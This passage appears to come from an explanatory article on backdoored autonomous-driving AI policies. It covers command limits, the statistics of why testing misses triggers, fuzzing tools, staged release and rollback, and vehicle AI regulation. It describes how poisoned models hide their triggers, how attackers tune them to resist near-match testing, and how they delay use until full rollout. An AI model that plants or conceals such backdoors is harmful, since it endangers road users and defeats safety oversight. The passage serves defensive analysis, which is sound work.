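Fixed limits work best against false braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared, they must start at least 37.5 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the software limits the front car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, about 5.4 metres is enough. With that limit, the policy could not make an emergency stop, so the car would need a separate braking system for that.

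Steering is harder to limit, because a car needs only a small movement to leave its lane. Suppose the software limits sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared and lets it rise by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. A car 2.09 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane would reach the line in about one second. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have moved 2.2 metres sideways by then. Stricter limits would give the driver more time but also prevent the car from swerving around a child.

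Limits on the policy's commands do not help when a backdoored policy keeps driving, as in *BadDreamer*, because those commands look normal. Emergency braking could help if it has its own sensors and software, but if it relies on the same network as the policy, the backdoor could cause both to fail. Emergency braking may also act too late, as it did in some crashes when Liu and colleagues tested a commercial vehicle.

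### Why ordinary testing misses the trigger

Companies test their cars over enormous distances, but a test reveals a backdoor only if the trigger appears. If something resembling the trigger occurs on average once every $m$ miles, the chance of meeting it at least once in $M$ miles is

$$P = 1 - e^{-M/m}$$

Suppose the trigger occurs naturally once every 10 million miles. A hundred test cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 300,000 miles in a month and have a 3% chance of meeting it. To have a 95% chance, they would have to drive 30 million miles, which would take more than eight years. If the attacker made a unique object to use as the trigger, the cars would never meet it in ordinary driving, however far they drove.

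Triggers based on common events are much easier to find by accident. The same hundred test cars would probably encounter Chen and colleagues' trigger, two passing cars, several times a day.

Ordinary performance scores are no substitute for meeting the trigger, and in *BadDreamer* they even favoured the poisoned models slightly.

#### Searching for failures

Automated tools can look for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Burbano and colleagues tried one called Acero on their backdoored cruise control. It controlled the car in front and, at each moment, chose whichever combination of throttle and brake most reduced the time to collision between the two cars behind:

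$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap between the cars}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Acero ran for more than 15 hours on each type of controller. It found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 with LQR, although the attackers' own manoeuvre could crash both every time. Acero rarely produced the right pattern of movements because it always took the step that looked most dangerous at that moment, whereas the attack first has to let the gap grow so that the victim speeds up.

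A different test would probably have found the fault. Engineers can measure how a cruise-control system responds to slow and fast cycles of speeding up and slowing down, and the fault would appear as an unusual peak in the response. The test works because the controller is simple and the engineer knows what kind of weakness to look for.

An end-to-end model has no such short list of weaknesses, but testers could insert common roadside objects into recorded scenes and check whether the planned path changes for no good reason. Testing 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each would take about 556 hours of simulated driving, which a company could split across many computers. The testers might not need the exact trigger, since the *BadDreamer* backdoor also responded to about a quarter of riders in blue. Attackers can make this harder by training the policy to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger,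 as Chen and colleagues did.

#### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small share of its cars and watches for problems before giving it to the rest. If 10,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 10 million miles in about a month, far more than a small test fleet. That makes accidental triggers easier to find, but an attacker can wait to use the trigger until every car has the new model.

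After an incident, the company can roll back to an earlier model. This limits the number of victims if the company recognises the problem quickly and the earlier model is clean. But poisoned clips may have been in the training data for several releases. Engineers who have a recording of the trigger can run each old version on it to find the most recent one that doesn't react. They therefore need to keep the old models and the recordings from every car that behaves strangely.

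### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, during development, production and use. They must also test their security measures and monitor for attacks. An annex lists threats such as attacks on back-end servers and tampering with a vehicle's software or data. The original text does not mention the data used to train driving models, so a manufacturer would have to identify poisoning as a risk in its own assessment.

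ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes a section on training data. Its scope includes dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but does not list deliberate tampering as a cause.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison their training data or the pretrained components used in training. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect training data and where it comes from. But under Article 2 of the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements don't apply directly to AI in vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under those laws for AI that performs a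 safety function.
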